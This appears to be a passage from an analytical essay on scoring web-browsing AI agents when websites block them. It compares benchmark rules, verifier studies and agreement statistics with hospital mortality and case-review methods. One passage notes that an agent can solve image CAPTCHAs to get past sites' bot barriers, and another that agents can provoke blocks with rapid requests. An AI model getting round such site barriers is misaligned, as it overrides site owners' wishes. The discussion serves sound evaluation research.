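Excusing failures because a page element did not respond is risky, because a fault in the agent's own software can look the same. Han found that a mismatch in image sizes made every click land at three-quarters of its intended coordinates. In another task, the agent clicked the same dropdown menu nine times and gave up, because the browser draws such menus outside the part of the page that the screenshot captures. To a judge who sees only actions and screenshots, both faults would look like an unresponsive page. Han could repair them, and on 24 tasks a version with corrected coordinates and some other changes succeeded 20 times instead of 8. A rule that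 excused these failures would have hidden most of that improvement. Whether to excuse them depends on the purpose of the score. Someone choosing between language models may want to set aside faults in the surrounding software, but those faults still affect customers who use the finished agent.

In *FocusMem*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) remove tasks instead of runs. Before comparing agents, they had a reference agent attempt every task on several benchmarks. A language model then audited each failed run for seven kinds of obstruction: unreachable sites, login walls, human-verification challenges, refusals by a site's security software, geographic restrictions, the site's own pop-ups, and advertisements that redirected the browser to another site. If one of these had caused the failure, Zhang and colleagues removed the task for every agent.

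The auditor's instructions lean towards blaming the agent. Wandering, looping, giving up, running out of steps and going to a login page that the task did not require all count as weaknesses of the agent. The instructions end with "When unsure, answer OK", where OK means that nothing outside the agent obstructed the run. Empty search results do not count as an obstruction, whereas the Universal Verifier excuses an agent that finds no result meeting all the user's conditions.

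Every agent faces the same list of tasks, so no agent can raise its score by claiming that a site blocked it. But the list depends on what happened to the reference agent on one occasion. If a site blocked only that agent, the task is dropped for the others too, even though they might have completed it. An agent that is blocked later, on a task still on the list, is marked as failing.

### Human help and second attempts

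A person can also clear the block and let the agent continue. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) sets rules for this in its revision of WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. A person may step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a website that the task requires. The evaluator may repeat a run only when an external problem, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage, clearly caused the failure. Reasoning errors, navigation errors and bugs in the agent do not justify a repeat, so the faults that Han found would count in full.

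Unlike the other designs, this approach lets the grader see what the agent does once the obstacle is gone. However, it takes human time, and the score no longer describes an agent working alone.

Every task in the revised benchmark names a website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. This makes blocks simpler to handle, because there is no other source the agent should have tried. The agent in the first section, which meets a CAPTCHA and buys the same seat on another site, could therefore succeed under the Universal Verifier but fail on this benchmark.

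Agent designers also disagree about whether a CAPTCHA is beyond an agent's control. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past one on their own. Han's agent can use an action for clicking on image-grid CAPTCHAs up to six times per task. If it gets through where another agent stops and reports the block, a grader has to decide whether to count this as skill or as a violation of the site owner's wishes.

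Second attempts can inflate a score if the grader is too ready to blame the website. Only failures are retried, so an agent can gain a success but never lose one it got by luck. Kar and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations that selectively discarded failures attributed to the environment, and mention two agents whose developers allowed up to five and up to ten retries per run. They instead give the agent a fixed number of attempts at every task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Their own agent solved 39.2% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, with one attempt and 50.3% with two. An extra attempt can therefore raise the score even when nobody has checked whether a website blocked the agent, and an evaluator who mistakes ordinary failures for blocks will give the agent part of that increase.

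The competition Han entered was much stricter. Its rules barred agents from restarting a task and gave no partial credit. An agent that could not reach a page had to submit an empty answer, so a blocked page counted against it as much as a mistake.

Many published scores come with no stated rule for excusing failures. Akkil and colleagues compared eleven earlier results on WebVoyager. Three of them, one for an agent called Wilbur (53% success) and two for versions of Agent-E (73.2% and 81.2%), counted CAPTCHAs and rate limits as failures. Akkil and colleagues list the treatment as unknown for the other eight, which include the highest scores, 89% for Browser Use and 90.5% for a version of Google's Project Mariner. Only three of the eleven stated the country in which the agent ran, although websites show different pages, and sometimes different obstacles, in different places.

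The missing information could matter a good deal. If blocks had stopped 9% of the runs behind the 81.2% result, excluding those runs would have raised the result to 89.2%, about the same as Browser Use's. The results also differ in other ways, such as who judged success and which tasks the developers removed as impossible, so we can't work out afterwards how much of any difference came from blocks. The same caution applies to OpenAI's agent, Operator. OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager, and Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on their version, which changed the tasks as well as the rules.

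### How often blocks occur

Two studies of live websites provide the most direct counts. Zhang and colleagues removed 45 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks (7.0%) and 34 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 (11.3%) because something outside the reference agent had blocked it. These figures probably underestimate how often that agent was blocked, given the instruction to answer OK when in doubt. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 100 Online-Mind2Web runs by an agent they had trained and found that access walls had stopped 9. The benchmark's judge counted all 9 as failures.

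Tang and colleagues identified these runs by looking for mentions of a CAPTCHA or a refusal in the agent's recorded reasoning, so they would have missed any block that the agent did not recognise. They also put each run in only one category, so if an agent was blocked and then clicked the same spot repeatedly, they could have classed the run as one of their 29 click loops. Still, their figure is close to the 11.3% that Zhang and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

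A block rate of about 10% matters more for a good agent than for a poor one. The agent that Tang and colleagues studied succeeds on about a third of the benchmark, so blocks in 9% of runs would account for about 13% of its failures. The best agent they list, a commercial agent called Navigator, succeeds 78.7% of the time. If blocks were equally common in Navigator's runs and always stopped it, they would account for about 42% of its failures. Unless blocks become rarer, the way verifiers treat them will affect comparisons between agents more as agents improve.

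*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a large effort to test agents under standard conditions, reports a much higher figure. It used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks and found an environmental barrier in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The shares were 56.4% for AssistantBench (web tasks), 43.8% for SciCode (scientific programming) and 40.3% for CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of research papers).

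Most of these barriers were technical problems rather than blocks by websites. In the two programming benchmarks, they included missing software packages. On AssistantBench, the language model looked for runs that ended without a final answer but had neither reached the step limit nor repeated the same failed action. It treated these as signs that the browser or the agent's software had crashed. Only 2.3% of successful AssistantBench runs had a barrier, as expected, because a run without an answer is very unlikely to succeed.

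On SciCode, 28.0% of successful runs also encountered a barrier, so a barrier does not always prevent success. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether an agent would have succeeded without the barrier or made another mistake later. To find out, they would have to save the run's state at the barrier, correct the problem and let the agent continue, which they could not afford. Their 40% figure is evidence that test environments often go wrong, but it is not an estimate of how many failures a grader should excuse.

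### The gap between process and outcome

The Universal Verifier's two measures also indicate how much the treatment of blocks could matter. Rosset and colleagues applied the verifier to runs by GPT-5 and by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft, on three benchmarks. The third, WebTailBench, consists of less common tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded by each measure and by the benchmark's own verifier.

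| Benchmark and agent | Benchmark's own verifier | Process | Outcome | Process minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6 | 49.0 | 37.9 | 11.1 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6 | 79.4 | 71.0 | 8.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2 | 25.8 | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0 | 64.9 | 48.6 | 16.3 |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6 | 39.6 | 23.2 | 16.4 |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 39.9 | 23.6 |

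The gap in the last column has several causes, so it does not equal the share of runs that met a block. A process score of 0.8 counts as a success, so an agent can lose up to a fifth of the points, get the final answer wrong and still pass on process. Out-of-stock products also widen the gap, and runs that reach the goal by a poor process narrow it.

Rosset and colleagues found at most 0.02 unrequested side effects per run, so these probably explain no more than about 2 of the 23.6 points in the last row. Small mistakes are a more likely cause. In the same runs, the verifier found about 0.5 invented or contradicted claims per run and nearly as many wrong selections, though many of these must have occurred in runs that failed on both measures. The diagnostic report has a code for failures caused by the environment, but the category totals combine these failures with miscounting, skipped steps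 and other execution errors.

A rough comparison is possible for Online-Mind2Web, where the gaps are 10.0 and 16.3 points and the two counts of blocked runs or tasks are 9% and 11.3%. Blocks could therefore explain a large part of the gap, but the counts come from other agents at other times, and some blocked agents had probably made enough mistakes to fail on process anyway.

The choice of measure changes the size of the gap between the two agents, but not which one is better. On WebTailBench, GPT-5 leads by 23.9 points on process and 16.7 on outcome. One possible reason for the smaller outcome lead is that a stronger agent more often gets far enough into a task to meet a late obstacle, such as a login wall at checkout.

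The benchmark's own verifier can affect scores even more than the treatment of blocks does. WebVoyager's verifier passed 90.6% of GPT-5's runs, 11.2 points above the process rate and 19.6 above the outcome rate. On WebTailBench, the benchmark's verifier and the process measure gave almost the same totals but disagreed on roughly a quarter of individual runs, so two graders can give an agent the same score while excusing different failures.

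### The same runs under different rules

Suppose Agent A attempts 100 tasks. It succeeds on 60, fails 25 through its own mistakes and is blocked on 15. Agent B attempts the same tasks, succeeds on 64, fails 33 through its own mistakes and is blocked on 3. The last row of the table assumes that 7 of A's 15 blocked runs and 1 of B's 3 succeed on a second attempt.

| Treatment of blocked runs | Agent A | Agent B |
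|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60/100 = 60% | 64/100 = 64% |
| Leave them out | 60/85 = 70.6% | 64/97 = 66.0% |
| Count them as successes | 75/100 = 75% | 67/100 = 67% |
| Try them again | 67/100 = 67% | 65/100 = 65% |

Agent B is better if blocks count as failures, and Agent A is better under every other rule. The judge that Tang and colleagues used and the Universal Verifier's outcome label would both produce the first row. The second row matches how Kar and colleagues discard runs. The Universal Verifier's process measure would produce the third row if the agents handled and reported every block properly and all their own mistakes were serious enough to fail on process. The rules of Akkil and colleagues would produce the fourth row if nobody stepped in to solve a CAPTCHA.

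Each treatment assumes that some share q of the blocked runs would have succeeded without the block, which makes Agent A's score (60 + 15q)/100. Counting blocks as failures sets q to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Leaving them out sets q to 60/85, or about 0.71, which assumes the agent would have done as well on the blocked tasks as on the others. That assumption is too generous if websites tend to block agents on difficult tasks, such as those that involve a purchase.

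Retrying a blocked run replaces the assumption about its outcome with evidence, but only if the block clears. Some of the 8 Agent A runs that failed a second time may have met the same CAPTCHA again, and the 67% score still counts those as failures. If the same share q of each agent's blocked runs would otherwise have succeeded, the two agents' scores are equal when 60 + 15q = 64 + 3q, which gives q = 1/3. Agent A deserves the higher rank only if q is greater than 1/3.

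## Judging one case or comparing with an expected rate

An SMR of 1.2 doesn't show which deaths better care would have prevented, and the analysts never have to decide. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, contrast this with case record review, in which doctors read the notes of patients who died and judge whether each death was preventable. A verifier is much more like these doctors than like a health agency, because it examines the record of one run and decides whether to blame the agent.

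Case record review can also test the sixth premise, that whatever remains after adjustment reflects conduct. If the premise holds for hospitals, those with high SMRs should also have more preventable deaths.

### A small signal among many deaths

*Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* (Lilford and Pronovost, 2010) argues that preventable deaths are too small a share of all deaths for mortality rates to be a good measure of a hospital's performance. A Harvard study of malpractice found that 0.25% of admissions led to a preventable death. If about 5% of admissions end in death, roughly one death in 20 is preventable. A hospital with twice the usual number of preventable deaths, and average in every other way, would have a standardised mortality ratio (SMR) of only 1.05. Yet SMRs varied by about 60% across UK hospitals.

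Risk adjustment cannot close this gap, because it removes only the differences between patients that analysts can identify and measure. The other differences still affect the SMR, as do chance and preventable deaths. Lilford and Pronovost call it the "case-mix adjustment fallacy" to attribute all the remaining variation to quality of care.

Girling, Hofer and colleagues (2012), in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, turned the argument into a model. They divided each hospital's death rate into a preventable and an unavoidable part, and calculated how much of the variation in SMRs could come from the preventable part. In simplified notation, the upper limit is

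(f × v)² / (m² × (1 − R²))

where f is the share of deaths that are preventable, and R² is the share of the variance in hospitals' death rates that case mix explains. The other two terms measure how much hospitals differ, as a standard deviation divided by the mean: v for preventable death rates and m for total death rates. Girling and colleagues took f as 6%, v as 0.4, m as 0.2 and R² as 0.8, which gives a limit of 7.2%.

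This comes from a hypothetical example in which hospitals of equal size average 1,000 deaths each. On average, about 60 of these deaths are preventable, with a standard deviation of 24 between hospitals. Total deaths have a standard deviation of 200. Adjustment removes four fifths of the variance, which leaves a standard deviation of about 89, so preventable deaths account for about 7% of the remaining variance (24²/89²). The true share may be lower, because some of the variation in preventable deaths may follow case mix, and adjustment removes that part too.

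Suppose an agency investigates the 2.5% of hospitals with the highest SMRs. According to the model, at most 9% of them would be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. At least ten of every eleven warnings would be false alarms, and the agency would miss at least the same share of the worst hospitals. Picking hospitals at random would be right 2.5% of the time, so using SMRs is better, but not by enough to justify penalties.

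The result depends heavily on the inputs. If 15% of deaths were preventable, up to 30% of the warnings could be correct. Larger differences between hospitals would have the same effect, but among 20 randomly chosen hospitals, the worst would on average need more than 15 times the preventable death rate of the best. Girling and colleagues doubt that hospitals in one health system differ that much. Their value for v is the least certain input, since they found no study of how preventable death rates vary between hospitals and estimated it from Dutch data on preventable injuries.

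The argument is weaker for treatments where skill strongly affects survival. Lilford and Pronovost accept that death rates can reveal poor practice in heart surgery, for example. A comparison of bypass surgery centres, such as the Italian one by D'Errigo and colleagues, is therefore more likely to detect poor care than a ratio for a whole hospital.

### Checking SMRs against patients' notes

Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, tested the premise directly in England. They selected 34 of the 141 acute hospital trusts (National Health Service organisations that run one or more hospitals) to cover the whole range of SMRs. Staff at each trust drew 100 deaths at random, for a total of 3,400. The team recruited 67 experienced doctors and assigned them to trusts they had no previous connection with.

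For each death, a doctor first decided whether a problem in care had contributed to it. This could be something the staff did, something they failed to do, or a complication of treatment. If so, the doctor graded the chance that the patient would have survived without the problem. Hogan and colleagues counted a death as preventable if that chance was more than 50%.

By this standard, 123 deaths (3.6%) were preventable. Trusts with higher SMRs had a slightly higher share of preventable deaths, but the difference was not statistically significant. An SMR of 100 means a trust had as many deaths as expected. A trust with an SMR of 115 would have a preventable share only 0.3 percentage points higher than a trust with an SMR of 105 (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). A second official version of the SMR gave nearly the same result.

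These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a high SMR mostly reflects poor care. For every 105 deaths at the first trust, the second has 115. If all ten extra deaths were preventable, the preventable share would rise by more than eight points, from 3.6% to about 12%. The doctors may have overlooked some preventable deaths, but even if they missed half of them, the estimated difference would only double, to 0.6 points.

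The doctors may also have been biased in the opposite direction. They could easily have looked up a trust's SMR or known its reputation, and so been more critical of trusts with high ratios. Hogan and colleagues note that the association was absent in the first round of review and weakly positive in the second, when the doctors knew the study was about that association.

The share of preventable deaths also fell between the two rounds, from 5.2% for deaths in 2009 to 3.0% for deaths in 2012/13. Care may have improved, but Hogan and colleagues list other explanations. The later patients seemed sicker, their notes recorded decisions against resuscitation more clearly, the question was worded differently, and reviewers may have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues. So reviewing individual cases can also produce a trend unrelated to the quality of care.

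### How far doctors agree about preventable deaths

Researchers often measure agreement between two judges with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two doctors in the English study independently reviewed the same 486 deaths, their kappa on whether a death was preventable was 0.45, with a wide confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

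This is typical of the field. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies and found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for reviewers' agreement on whether deaths were preventable. In one of those studies, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had doctors review 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that the reviewers thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but rated only 6% as probably or definitely preventable. Girling and colleagues used the 6% figure in their model.

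Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed the 383 reviews from the veterans' hospitals together with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. Real differences between deaths accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings in the British data and 23% in the American data. The rest came from differences in how strict reviewers were and, to a much greater extent, from inconsistency between one review and the next.

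Averaging several independent reviews reduces this noise. If a single review has reliability r, meaning the share of variation that reflects real differences, the average of k reviews has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single review has a reliability (r) of 0.25, it takes 12 reviews of the same death to reach 0.8, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for a decision about a single death. Few hospitals could review every death 12 times.

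Noise also inflates the number of deaths that doctors call preventable. Most deaths have a low chance of being preventable, so random errors push many more of them above a cut-off than below it. In the British data, 9.3% of reviews rated the death as probably or definitely preventable. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the estimated noise, less than 1% of deaths remained in those categories. If the true share were 1% and the other inputs stayed the same, the limit in Girling and colleagues' model would fall from 7.2% to 0.2%.

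Using a cut-off can also distort the total. Abel and Lyratzopoulos imagine 100 deaths that each had a 60% chance of being preventable. Better care would have averted about 60 of them, but a reviewer who counts every death above 50% would report 100. If each death had a 20% chance, better care would have averted about 20, but the reviewer would report none. A verifier makes the same mistake if it gives full credit to every blocked run that would probably have succeeded. Adding up the probabilities would avoid this, provided the judges' estimates were accurate.

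Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that doctors' estimates are accurate enough. They cite evidence that doctors judge care more harshly when they know the patient did badly, and they find no proof that a rating of 60% corresponds to a real chance of 60%. They would rather have reviewers rate the quality of care and use the ratings only to rank cases. A web agent's process score is a similar rating, although the verifier awards points for specific criteria.

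### How far people agree about web agents

Rosset and colleagues checked the Universal Verifier against human judgements of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench. Browserbase supplied outside annotators for another 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people judging each run. These annotators saw the task, the agent's run and the rubric without its scores. After giving their verdicts, they saw the verifier's verdict and reasons and could revise their own.

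Before seeing the verifier's output, pairs of annotators agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.57. They agreed less about process, the measure used to excuse blocks, which depends more on what people consider reasonable conduct. Their yes-or-no verdicts on process matched for 72.8% of runs, with a kappa of 0.45. When Rosset and colleagues instead converted the annotators' rubric scores into verdicts with the usual threshold of 0.8, the kappa was 0.36.

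The table compares the verifier's judgments with the people's. A missed success is a run that the people passed and the verifier failed, and a false pass is the reverse.

| Human labels | Measure | Kappa | Missed successes | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts, 140 runs | Outcome | 0.64 | 32% | 1% |
| | Process | 0.59 | 24% | 4% |
| Outside annotators before seeing the verifier's verdict, 106 runs | Outcome | 0.39 | 62% | 5% |
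| | Process | 0.43 | 32% | 23% |
| Outside annotators after seeing it, 106 runs | Outcome | 0.63 | 35% | 4% |
| | Process | 0.50 | 9% | 25% |

Missed successes are given as a percentage of the runs that people passed, and false passes as a percentage of the runs they failed. The first two rows probably make the verifier look more accurate than it is, because its designer measured agreement on these same 140 runs while improving it.

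Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcome, they base this on a kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs of the verifier, but annotators gave the labels behind that figure after seeing the verifier's verdict. Comparing independent judgements is fairer, and on those the verifier's kappa is 0.39, while the annotators' is 0.57. The conclusion is better supported for process, where the verifier's kappa on independent labels is 0.43, within the human range of 0.36 to 0.45.

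The outcome percentages represent quite few runs. Before seeing the verifier's verdict, the annotators passed 29 of the 106 runs. The verifier passed 15, including 11 of those 29. Afterwards the annotators passed only 17, including the same number that the verifier had passed, so most of the improvement in kappa came from annotators changing passes to failures.

The individual verdicts show the same pattern. Annotators changed 34 (16.6%) of their outcome verdicts, and 33 of these changes brought them into agreement with the verifier. In 31 cases they changed a success to a failure. They also changed 25 process verdicts, 24 of them towards the verifier's.

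Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, and the annotator at first trusted the result, but the verifier pointed to a cheaper car still visible on the page. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Anyone can check such errors against the screenshots.

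Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. To separate the two effects, Rosset and colleagues could have shown some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict and counted how many accepted it. Without such a test, the lower figure of 0.39 may understate the verifier's accuracy, because people overlook details, and the higher figure of 0.63 may overstate it. Hogan and colleagues had a similar problem, because doctors could look up a trust's SMR before judging its care.

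### Why the kappas cannot be ranked

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is as well as on how carefully people judge, so the annotators' higher kappa (0.57, compared with the doctors' 0.45) does not show that web agents are easier to judge.

*Consequences of the emergency response to COVID-19* reviewed deaths in one UK city during the pandemic. Reviewers graded how avoidable each death was on a six-point scale and agreed 79% of the time. Two versions of kappa gave 0.75 and 0.27 for the same ratings. The first assumes that reviewers guessing at random would use all six grades equally, so they would agree by chance one time in six. The second uses the actual frequency of each grade, and its value of 0.27 implies chance agreement of about 71%. Chance agreement is this high because the panel graded 80% of deaths "definitely not avoidable", so two people could agree often without reading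 the notes.

The same effect appears in the verifier study. After the annotators saw the verifier's verdicts, their agreement with each other on outcome rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Kappa fell because they passed fewer runs, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to 63%.

It also explains how the verifier could match the annotators on raw agreement but have a lower kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Its outcome verdicts agreed with their independent labels on 79% of runs, almost exactly the rate at which annotators agreed with each other. But the verifier passed so few runs that much of this agreement came from the large number of failures.

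Even without this problem, the studies asked different questions. Hogan and colleagues asked whether a patient who had died would probably have survived with better care. The annotators judged whether an agent had reached a goal or acted well, in both successful and failed runs. Nobody asked them whether a particular failure was controllable, so their kappas don't measure agreement on that. Kappa is better used to compare two judges on the same cases with the same labels. On the 140 in-house runs, for example, the verifier's outcome kappa was 0.64 and the WebVoyager verifier's was 0.31.

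### What each method can and cannot tell a grader

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each run, which a verifier can provide but a standardized mortality ratio (SMR) cannot. The verifier needs only the record of that run, not data on how other agents did. It can also give a reason for its judgment, which helps a developer decide what to fix. Lilford and Pronovost prefer direct checks of clinical practice because they too show what to fix. If an audit finds that patients did not get anticoagulants before hip surgery, the hospital knows what to do next.

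However, the verdict depends heavily on which language model is the judge. Rosset and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the model that applied them. With GPT-5.2, the verifier passed none of the runs that the in-house experts had marked as outcome failures. With GPT-4o, it passed 34% of those runs, but it also wrongly rejected half as many successful ones. Taking a majority vote over repeated scorings by one model does not change that model's general strictness or leniency. The formula for averaging reviews assumes independent judges, and repeated requests to one model are not independent.

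Comparing outcomes with an expected rate avoids the need to judge each case, and some individual errors cancel out in a large total. But the total can't be used to judge a single death or run, and the hospital evidence shows that it can be a poor guide even to overall conduct when preventable deaths are rare.

This last weakness may matter less for web agents, because their controllable failures are not rare. By the estimates in the previous section, blocks account for about 13% of a weak agent's failures and perhaps 42% of a strong agent's. Most of the remaining failures are probably the agent's own mistakes. A difference in total failures between two agents is therefore much more likely to reflect their conduct than a difference in deaths between two hospitals is.

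The rarity of blocks creates the opposite problem when runs are judged individually. Suppose a verifier recognises 85% of blocked runs and wrongly excuses 10% of the agent's own failures. Among 100 failures by the weak agent, it correctly excuses about 11 of the 13 blocked runs and wrongly excuses about 9 of the other 87, so nearly half of its excuses are wrong. For the strong agent, only about one in seven of its excuses would be wrong.

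A developer who has measured these error rates on a human-labelled sample can still correct the total. Twenty excuses among 100 failures would imply about 13 real blocks, because 85% of 13 plus 10% of 87 is about 20. The correction would give the agent a fairer score, but the training software would still reward the wrong runs.

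## Conditions met and conditions brought about

A verifier that detects every block can still excuse blocks it shouldn't, because agents sometimes cause their own. The argument's second premise requires a grader to record outside conditions separately from the agent's conduct. Hospitals face the same difficulty with illness, since a patient's record lists conditions present on arrival alongside those that began on the ward.

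### Why hospitals do not adjust for complications

Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients who are equally ill on arrival. At Hospital C, 5% of patients develop serious infections. At Hospital D, where staff wash their hands less often, 15% do. In both hospitals, 20% of the infected patients and 2% of the others die.

| | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 50, of whom 10 die | 150, of whom 30 die |
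| Other patients | 950, of whom 19 die | 850, of whom 17 die |
| All deaths | 29 | 47 |
| Expected deaths, ignoring infection | 38 | 38 |
| SMR, ignoring infection | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| Expected deaths, adjusting for infection | 29 | 47 |
| SMR, adjusting for infection | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the adjustment, expected deaths are based on the two hospitals' average death rate, and Hospital D has 24% more deaths than expected. The adjustment makes the two hospitals look equally good, although Hospital D's poor hygiene caused 18 deaths.

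Poor hygiene leads to infection, and infection leads to death. Adjusting for infection means comparing infected patients only with other infected patients. Once a patient has an infection, the hygiene that led to it makes no further difference in this example, so the adjustment removes the effect the analysts wanted to measure. Statisticians call this over-adjustment. Kidney disease that a patient already had on arrival also raises the risk of death, but the hospital's care cannot have caused it, so adjusting for it removes only a difference between patients.

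Some patients get infections even with excellent care. A model that does not adjust for infection still accounts for this, because its expected deaths include those that follow the usual number of infections among similar patients. Only deaths above the expected number count against Hospital D.

A model's accuracy in predicting death does not show which conditions belong in it. Infection predicts death very well in this example, so adding it would improve the model's predictions, but it would also hide Hospital D's poor care.

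### Present-on-admission codes

American insurance claims listed a patient's diagnoses without showing when each one began until October 2007, when hospitals started to add that information. According to *Development of a validation algorithm for 'present on admission' flagging*, the Australian state of Victoria had required similar marks since the mid-1980s.

Each diagnosis on an American claim now carries a present-on-admission code, and these codes also affect payment. According to CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Conditions*, a 2005 law required Medicare to identify conditions that are costly or common, that raise the payment for a stay, and that hospitals "could reasonably have prevented" by following guidelines. CMS's *Coding* lists when Medicare pays the higher rate for these conditions.

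| Code | Meaning | Higher payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Y | The patient had the condition on admission | Yes |
| N | The patient did not have it on admission | No |
| U | The records are too poor to tell | No |
| W | The clinician cannot determine when it began | Yes |

A fifth code, 1, marks diagnoses exempt from reporting. The difference between U and W is also useful for scoring agents. Incomplete records (U) count against a hospital because it is responsible for keeping them, but real medical uncertainty (W) does not.

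A condition counts as present on admission if it began before a doctor ordered the admission, according to a 2023 guide to Medicare's measures that the Nebraska Hospital Association distributes. This includes conditions that develop in the emergency department before the order, even if the same hospital runs the department. The present-on-admission code therefore shows whether a condition began before or after the order, which is not quite the same as who caused it.

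Medicare's death measures had to handle complications before these codes were available, so they adjust for a possible complication only if it also appears in the previous twelve months' claims. Suter and colleagues explain that adjusting without this check would make the measures less able to detect differences in the quality of care.

The rule can give a hospital too little allowance or too much. If a patient arrives with kidney failure that no doctor had recorded before, the hospital gets no allowance for it. If another patient recovered from kidney failure last winter and the hospital causes it again through a drug error, the hospital still gets an allowance.

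Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims to Inform Hospital Quality Measure Risk*, tested the effect of having Medicare rely on present-on-admission codes wherever hospitals supplied them. They recalculated results for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia using claims from 2015 to 2018. For heart attack deaths, the model counted an average of 7.1 conditions per patient, up from 6.5. Its score on the discrimination test used for the Italian heart surgery model rose from 0.728 to 0.774.

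The change in handling a few ambiguous diagnoses also affected how hospitals compared with each other. Triche and colleagues divided hospitals into fifths by their adjusted death rates. Excluding small rural hospitals, 27% moved to a different fifth for heart attack, 29% for pneumonia and 17% for heart failure. Almost all moved by only one fifth.

It is less certain that the new standings are more accurate. Triche and colleagues did not check the codes against patients' notes. They cite an American study in which the codes matched an independent review for 74.3% of records, and an Australian one in which agreement was 93.4%. Hospitals assign the codes themselves, which gives them an opportunity to miscode.

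*Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models From Medicare* (Krumholz, Coppi and colleagues, 2019) found a similar improvement in prediction. Medicare exempts a list of diagnoses from present-on-admission codes because hospitals can normally assume that they predate admission. As an extra precaution, a panel of clinicians removed from the list any that could plausibly result from poor care. One was palliative care, which a patient may need because of an illness already incurable on arrival or because treatment in the hospital failed.

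### Why a site refused the agent

Blocks do not come with a code for their cause, and the page an agent sees may not explain it. The site may be down for everyone, it may block all automated visitors, or it may block this agent because of its pattern of requests, its browser or its network address.

When an agent cannot reach a site, only an outage that affects every visitor is plainly outside its influence. An agent cannot change a site's policy against automated visitors, but it can often choose another site if the task allows one. If the site blocked the agent for sending a burst of rapid requests, the agent caused the block.

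A person's attempt at the same task can rule out some of these explanations. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as making purchases and booking appointments, on 144 live websites. Its software intercepts the final request so that no real order goes through. A person completed every task in the same recording environment before any agent was tested. If a site later stops an agent, it is probably not blocking everyone, although it may have changed or broken down since. The person's run does not show whether the site blocks all automated visitors or only this one.

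The reason for a block can greatly change a score. In a new example, Agent A meets a block in 25 of 100 runs and succeeds in 60 of the other 75. Agent B attempts the same tasks, meets a block in 5 runs and succeeds in 76 of the other 95. Suppose the 5 blocks that B met also stopped A and would have stopped any agent.

| Treatment of blocked runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 60/75 = 80% | 76/95 = 80% |
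| Count them all as failures | 60/100 = 60% | 76/100 = 76% |
| Leave out only the 5 that stopped both agents | 60/95 = 63.2% | 76/95 = 80% |

If A's other 20 blocks came from an outage that ended before B started, A was unlucky, and 80% is the best estimate of how it would normally do, assuming the blocked tasks were no harder than the rest. If A sent requests so quickly that 20 sites blocked it, while B worked at a normal pace and got in, A's score should be about 63%. The numbers of successes, failures and blocks are the same in both cases.

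A grader who copied the hospital model and treated a block as a condition of the run would over-adjust whenever the agent had caused the block. The expected success rate would be zero in blocked runs and 80% in the others. That gives 60 expected successes for A and 76 for B, which is what each achieved, so both agents would appear average. The same thing happened to Hospital D when the analysts adjusted for infection.

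The grader could instead ignore blocks when calculating expected successes. The two agents average 68 successes, so A has 0.88 times the expected number and B has 1.12 times. This method is reasonable if A provoked its extra blocks, because it penalizes A only for having more blocks than usual, but it is unfair if an outage caused them.

As a compromise modeled on Medicare's twelve-month rule, scorers could excuse a block only if the same site had recently blocked other agents on similar tasks. This would produce errors like those of Medicare's rule. Scorers would not excuse an agent for an outage that began that morning, but they would excuse a careless agent on a site that had recently blocked other careless agents.

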